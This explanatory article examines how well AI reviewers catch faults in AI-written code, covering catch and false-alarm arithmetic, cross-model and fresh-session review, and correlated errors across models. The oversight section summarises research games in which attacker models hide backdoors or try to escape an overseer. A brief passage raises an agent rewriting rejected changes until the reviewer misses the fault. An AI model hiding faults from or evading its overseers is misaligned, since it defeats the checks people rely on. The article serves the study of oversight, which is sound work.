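Suppose a share *p* of an author's work is sound, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and its false-alarm rate is *a*. The faulty share is then 1 − *p*, and the reviewer lets through 1 − *c* of it. It also lets through 1 − *a* of the sound work. Dividing the faulty work that gets through by all the work that gets through gives

faulty share of released work = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p(1 − a)]

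Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent checks 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 10 of the faulty changes and 4 of the 80 sound ones. The team releases the remaining 86 changes, 10 of which are faulty, so the faulty share falls from 20 percent to 11.6 percent.

A reviewer that halts faulty work more often than sound work lowers the faulty share, even if it could never have written the work itself. Review multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound work by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the fraction of faulty work halted and *a* is the fraction of sound work halted. This factor is below one whenever *c* is greater than *a*, and it has no term for how well the reviewer writes code. A reviewer that halted changes at random would have equal rates and leave the faulty share unchanged.

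All nine settings in the Claude study meet this condition. Shen and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to Django, where the stricter tests reject 16.7 percent of the patches that pass the ordinary ones. Review by Opus at medium effort would reduce that share to 9.1 percent, and review by Haiku at high effort to 10.3 percent. The Opus review costs about twelve times as much for the additional 1.2 points, but it is still under ten cents and may be well worth paying for where a fault is expensive.

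The formula treats every fault as equally harmful and leaves out the delay to sound changes that the reviewer halts. It also assumes that rejected changes stay out, but in practice a coding agent revises them and submits them again. If the agent repairs the fault, the team gets more sound work than the formula predicts, but if it only rewrites the change until the reviewer misses the fault, the effective catch rate falls.

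### When a better author makes most halts wrong

Now suppose the author model improves until 95 percent of its work is sound, and its remaining faults are subtler, so the reviewer catches only 20 percent of them. The false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer halts 10 of the 50 faulty ones and about 48 of the 950 sound ones, so about 83 percent of its halts are false alarms. The reviewer still helps, but it lowers the faulty share of accepted changes only from 5 percent to 4.2 percent.

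Much of this change comes from the author's improvement rather than the subtler faults. Even if the reviewer had still caught 50 percent of the faulty changes, about 66 percent of the halts would have been false alarms, because so few faulty changes remain.

The catch rate could realistically fall steeply as the model writing the work gets stronger, at least outside coding. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong math answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on very difficult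 math, Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct and could not identify the errors of stronger models.

A more capable reviewer may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were generally better reviewers. But GPT-4o's advantage over a much smaller model shrank as the author became stronger, because both missed most of the errors. Reviewers also accepted strong authors' correct answers slightly more often, so the false-alarm rate may fall a little as the author improves. In the example, the rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1 percent for even half the halts to be right.

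People may start to override such a reviewer, much as Abdo and Brom told their agent to stop asking after a false alarm. An engineer who investigates its halts finds nothing wrong about five times out of six, and each investigation delays a change that somebody is waiting for. When the reviewer is right, it prevents a failure, which is much harder to notice than a delay. If people overrode four in five halts without reading them, the faulty share in the example would rise back to almost 4.9 percent, and the reviewer would be close to useless. None of these studies measured how overrides rise with false alarms, but it is fairly safe to predict that they do.

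OpenAI's formula for review comments implies that a halt can be worth reading even when it is probably wrong, if the possible fault is serious. It helps if the halt is quick to check. In the Claude study, 216 of the 232 rejections included a concrete input with its result, or a command the reviewer had run. An engineer can repeat such a test in a minute, whereas a general objection might take an hour to settle. A team could require such a demonstration for every blocking finding and let the reviewer report its other concerns as comments.

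The reviewer could also have a third option. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a cheap reviewer that scores each answer and can call on a more reliable but expensive check. If the scores are calibrated (for example, about 70 percent of answers scored at 70 percent are right), the best policy is to accept high scores, reject low ones and send the middle range to the expensive check. This could reduce the number of doubtful halts that people have to deal with. But if the cheap reviewer gives a high score to an answer with a subtle fault, that answer would never reach the expensive check.

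### Several weak reviewers for one strong author

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, reported that several weak reviewers could improve a stronger author model's results. The author model wrote 16 answers to each question. Reviewers built on two cheaper models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, each checked one aspect of an answer, such as its logic or edge cases, and voted to approve or reject it. The system then selected the answer with the most approvals.

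| Author model and task | One answer | Most common of 16 answers | Answer chosen by weaker reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, math | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, coding | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, math | 68.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, coding | 94% | 95% | 92% |

The weaker reviewers clearly helped Gemini-1.5-Pro. Lifshitz and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, the stronger author on most of the tests, and in all four subjects it did at least as well when they used no reviewers and chose its most common answer. Much of GPT-4o's gain therefore seems to have come from writing 16 answers. The coding test had only 100 tasks, so its differences of a few points could be chance.

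Later work improved on simple voting. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, found that individual reviewers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points, so giving each an equal vote underuses the good ones. Weighting reviewers by accuracy improved results by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but learning the weights took a large set of questions with known answers. Their system, Weaver, needs far fewer because it estimates each reviewer's accuracy mostly from how often the reviewers agree with one another. This works best if their mistakes are independent, since reviewers that make the same mistakes would agree and look accurate.

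Choosing the best of 16 answers is easier than judging one, because reviewers only have to rank a good answer above the others. A reviewer that is equally too strict or too lenient with all of them does no harm. A reviewer that can only accept or reject has to decide whether a single change is good enough. If any one review can block the change, adding reviews catches more bad code but also blocks more good code. In Dong's experiment, the catch rate rose from 10.7 percent with one review to 30.0 percent with eight, but the eight reviews also blocked 16.0 percent of the correct functions. Twenty reviews pooled from three families of models caught 48.2 percent and blocked 36.0 percent of the correct code. If 95 percent of the work were sound, about 91 percent of the rejections after eight reviews would be false alarms.

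### Oversight of a model that hides its faults

AI safety researchers also study authors that try to get past the reviewer. For *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had models of different ability play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. In one game, the attacker hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer has to find it.

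Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then estimated how well a weaker overseer could control a stronger model, either directly or through a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap in general ability grew, at a rate that depended on the game. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped attackers much more than overseers, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

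These attackers were told to deceive, while most faults in a coding agent's work are honest errors. An agent that misreads a requirement isn't choosing the mistake its reviewer is least likely to notice, and it often leaves evidence such as a failing test. The success rates from the games are therefore a poor guide to ordinary code review. Zhou and colleagues' results are closer to ordinary review, and they also suggest that review gets harder as the author improves, even when it isn't trying to deceive.

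### Running the code instead of reasoning about it

Reviewers often need to be as skilled as the author because they check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. Zhou and colleagues found that in 39 percent of cases where reviewers rejected a correct answer to a hard question, they had made a mistake in their own solution. A reviewer doesn't need to solve the problem if it can run a test that settles whether the answer is correct.

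Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give an example from Django. To resolve an issue, an agent had to make one kind of database query accept only the values true and false. Its patch rejected any value that wasn't in the list (True, False), and it included a test. The patch looks right, but it still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer that only reads the patch has to remember this quirk and realize that it applies here. A reviewer that runs the query with the value 1 sees the fault immediately, though it still has to think of trying 1 and know that the query should refuse it, which takes less knowledge of Python.

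Guo and colleagues tested six reviewer models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, on patches written by GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Most of the faulty patches left out something the issue required, which is hard to see in a list of changes. In a small first set, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine such patches when it saw only the changed code. Giving reviewers an organized summary, with unchecked warnings about what might be missing, made them more likely to reject both good and faulty patches. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of the faulty patches but also rejected 86 percent of the good ones.

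When given the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms on 122 new patches than they had with the organized summary. Two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, judged every patch correctly. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of how well a reviewer did. This performance is an upper limit because the same tests had determined which patches counted as faulty, so the reviewers mostly had to follow the test results.

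A team reviewing new work has no official tests, so someone has to write them. Guo and colleagues had a model generate a test for each issue and kept it only if it failed on the original code because the requested behavior was missing. This removes tests that would pass whatever the patch did. They then ran the test on the patched code and gave a reviewer the result. On new GPT-5.4 patches, this process caught 76 percent of the faults but rejected 66 percent of the good patches, which is too many for a gate. Most of these false alarms occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide alone. The Claude reviewers could also write and run tests, but at best they still missed about half of the wrong patches. Access to tools reduces the capability a reviewer needs only if the reviewer or someone else can write the right test.

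A fixed check also catches only what its author anticipated. Dong compared an ordinary program with an AI auditor on reports of scientific results. The program checked whether each number in a report matched its source. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In Dong's system, a failed check blocks the work whatever the AI auditor concludes. An AI finding without a failed check to support it either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on how the team configures the system. This division is sensible because the program's findings are easy to verify and the auditor's are more likely to be wrong.

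Neither human nor AI reviewers can reliably enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Across all their readings, auditors from three model families never flagged 57 of Dong's 110 defective functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those cases, the specification didn't determine the result the hidden tests expected. A reviewer that notices such a gap should ask the person who requested the work about it.

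## Fresh session or different model: can independence replace capability?

A team that can't get a stronger reviewer can try a more independent one. In fresh-session review, the model that wrote the code checks it in a new session, without the earlier conversation. In cross-model review, a different model checks it. Vendors encourage both. According to Anthropic's *best practices*, a fresh session improves code review because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". In March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets Codex review code inside Claude Code, and *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) describes an experimental setting that lets the review block the work.

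### What a new session removes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) contains the cleanest test of a new session. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The patch stayed the same, and only its place in the conversation changed. The model rated it in the same response, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new session where the patch appeared in a user's message.

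The score measures how often a patch that passed its tests got a higher rating than one that failed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model rated its own patches, the score was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. The score fell mainly because the model gave its failing patches higher ratings. When it rated another model's patches in the same formats, the score stayed at 0.99.

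In a related test on insecure patches, telling a model in a new session that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias therefore seems to come from the conversation rather than from knowing who wrote the patch. A team can remove it by opening a new session, provided the orchestrator doesn't paste its own account of the work into the prompt, as it often did in Abdo and Brom's workflow.

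A score of 0.99 also suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognize. The Claude reviewers in the previous section accepted many wrong patches that had passed their ordinary tests. A new session can remove a bias, but it doesn't give the model any new ability to find faults.

### Thirty artefacts with 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared review in a new session with review by a different model. The reviews covered ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran each of ten kinds of review three times on every artefact, for a total of 900 review sessions.

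Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall, both measured here against the planted errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an artefact has five planted errors and a reviewer reports six findings, two of which match planted errors, precision is 33 percent, recall is 40 percent and F1 is 36 percent.

| Reviewer | Given the original request? | F1 | Precision | Recall |
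|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Yes, in the conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
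| Opus 4.6, fresh session as a sub-agent | Yes | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | Yes, in the conversation | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Fresh-session review scored 28.6 percent and same-session review 27.1 percent, which isn't a significant difference. The fresh session found slightly fewer planted errors and did better only on precision. An earlier preprint by Song had reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, but it tested only the first of three runs. The fresh-session score was 37.2 percent in that run and about 25 and 24 percent in the other two.

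The two reviewers also had different information, since only the same-session reviewer had seen the request. When a fresh session got the request too, it scored 23.8 percent. Reviewers still need the requirements, because without them they can't know, for example, that the online shop's reset links should expire after thirty minutes.

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from fresh-session review, and it was worse. GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight outside model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. It had the highest precision, so it would raise few false alarms as a gate, but it missed at least three quarters of the errors.

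### One model twice or two models once

Two reviewers with the same score may find different errors. Song measured the overlap between reviews with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. In the first run, a fresh-session review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, and at least one found 85, so the overlap was 41 percent.

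Those 85 errors are 56.7 percent of the total. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus found only 64, or 42.7 percent, and the difference is significant. But GPT-5.4 was also a better reviewer than Opus. On the 29 artefacts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent of the errors and the mixed pair found 57 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage may come simply from including GPT-5.4.

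The overlap between single reviews is better evidence that a different model reviews the work differently. Across all the runs, the errors found by two fresh sessions of Opus overlapped by 52 percent, and those found by a fresh session and a same-session review by 60 percent. The overlap was 46 percent between Opus and GPT-5.4, and 37 percent between Opus and Gemini Flash. Changing the model somewhat changed which errors were found, but Opus found much the same errors in a new session. The overlap with Flash is low partly because Flash found so few errors.

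Which reviewer did better also depended on the material. On documents, all six kinds of cross-model review beat all four kinds of review by Opus. On code, fresh-session review by Opus had the highest F1, 40.7 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Song gives no margins of error for these figures, and there were only ten artefacts of each type. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false findings to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool of the author model didn't exist.

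### Problems with the records

Song audited the records before the final analysis and disclosed several problems. The 360 reviews by Opus exist only as files transcribed by another Claude session, without the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one same-session run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Those findings may not have come from a review, so Song excluded the run. Including it would lower the same-session score from 27.1 to 24.5 percent and probably overstate the advantage of fresh sessions.

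Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models. The comparison between Opus and the outside models depends on the remaining Opus records, which nobody can check.

The scoring also has weaknesses. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, so a finding on the right line could count even if it described the wrong fault. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Opus found. A real error that Claude hadn't planted counted as a false alarm. Song didn't check the matches by hand. There is also no record of which folder GPT-5.4 could read while reviewing, although none of its findings mention the answer files.

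Results for the possible pairings of runs ranged from 44.7 to 56.7 percent, and the mixed pair's result was among the best. Song then ran the same comparison on an older public benchmark and found no detectable advantage for mixing models. The second comparison used different models and a different task, so it doesn't refute the first result, but it's a reason not to base a policy on that result.

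### Claude and Codex review each other

Xiang and colleagues used hidden tests to grade the work, which avoids the matching problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running any code, and the reviewer's final program replaced the original.

| Author | Reviewer | Solutions that passed | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Cost per problem |
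|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's review raised Codex's result by 18.1 points, but Claude alone scored slightly higher than the pair for about half the price. Codex got most of the gain, 12.9 points, by reviewing its own solutions, and the six extra problems solved with Claude's review could be due to chance.

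Codex's first answers may simply contain more mistakes for a review to catch. Codex took 39 seconds per problem on average and Claude took 86, so Claude may have done more checking before it answered. That would also explain why Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work.

The last two rows are the most useful for judging independence. Of the ten problems Claude failed, Codex and Claude each fixed three. Codex should have fixed more if a different model helps because it has different blind spots, though ten failures are too few to rule out a benefit. The harm is easier to see, since Codex broke 13 working programs and Claude broke three. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with a new one that failed.

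Some of the fixes may have corrected formatting rather than code. One that Xiang and colleagues inspected only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading Codex's answer. They didn't classify all the fixes, so the number of such cases is unknown. A formatting check would have been much cheaper than a review by Claude.

### Faults that models recognize in their own code

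Codex's improvement on its own solutions shows that a model can make a mistake it is capable of avoiding. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested this with security faults. They asked five models to write programs for 50 ordinary tasks. They then proved that some of the code was vulnerable by using a solver, a program that searches for an input that triggers a fault.

A typical fault occurs when a C program allocates memory. Room for *n* whole numbers takes *n* × 4 bytes. If *n* is 1,073,741,825 and the computer multiplies in 32 bits, the result wraps around to 4. The program then starts writing a billion numbers into space for one, and an attacker who controls *n* may be able to exploit that. The fix is one line that rejects excessively large values of *n*.

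Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the proven faults back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Telling the models to write secure code in the first place had only reduced the share of programs that the analysis flagged from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. The models could apparently recognize such faults but mostly did so only when reviewing.

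The 79 percent probably overstates how well the models review code, because Blain and Noiseux report no matching test on sound code. A model that calls all code vulnerable would score 100 percent, and one of the five, Mistral Large, scored 17 out of 17. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The models are also fairly old, and Blain and Noiseux run the company that makes the analysis tool. Even so, a separate security review by the model that wrote the code is cheap, and this result suggests that it finds faults that telling the model to be careful doesn't prevent.

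### Different models often make the same mistakes

All seven models in the larger part of that study left out the memory check. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models learned this from public C code, most of which also lacks the check. Such shared mistakes, called correlated errors, limit what a team gains by adding a second model. If two reviewers each miss half of all faults, only a quarter get past both when their misses are unrelated, but half still do when they miss exactly the same faults.

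Song's two reviewers missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. One found 56 of the 150 errors and the other found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they should together have found about 96. They found 85, which was still more than either found alone. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer brought the total to only 87.

The earlier large study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected from random choice.

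After accounting for the other factors measured, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about two points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure of similarity. This trend makes it harder for a team to find a reviewer that is both strong and independent.

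Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A code reviewer that shares the author's misconception would approve a faulty change in the same way.

Recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on numerical estimates, errors weren't detectably more similar within a model family than between families,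 so changing vendors doesn't guarantee independence.

A second model may still be useful as a reviewer, because these studies mostly measured how models answer questions, and checking is a different task. The models Blain and Noiseux tested all tended to write the same memory fault, yet they usually recognized it when asked. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) did measure checking, and found that models often favored solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Checking by a model from another family was often more useful than self-checking. As models got stronger, they became worse at checking their own answers and better at checking those of other families. These results favor using a reviewer from another model family, provided the reviewer is strong.

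### Separating context, model and capability

The benefit of a new session is the easiest to isolate, because Khullar and colleagues changed nothing else. A new session stops the model from judging its own work too leniently. Song's results suggest that this benefit may be small in ordinary review, and that a new session doesn't much change which errors the model finds. A team should use one anyway, because it requires little more than the extra reading.

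A different model seems to add coverage, judging by the lower overlap in Song's data. It is unclear how much of this comes from the difference itself, because every outside reviewer also differed from Opus in ability and worked in a new session. The same problem affects the best result in Xiang and colleagues' study, where Claude was both a different model from Codex and a better programmer. When the different model was weaker, the results got worse.

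The evidence for capability is stronger, though not conclusive. GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points higher than Gemini Flash in Song's experiment when both had the request, but whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how one counts the failed calls. To separate the three effects, researchers would need reviewers from different model families that are equally good at the task when working alone. They would then test each reviewer on its own work and on the others' work, in a new session and, where possible, in the same one, with identical prompts. Song proposes an experiment much like this.

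Until somebody runs it, a team that can afford two reviews of an important change could reasonably give one to the author model in a new session and the other to a strong model from another company. If the team can afford only a lightweight outside model, a second new session with the author model is probably at least as good. A test that can fail is likely to be more useful than either review.
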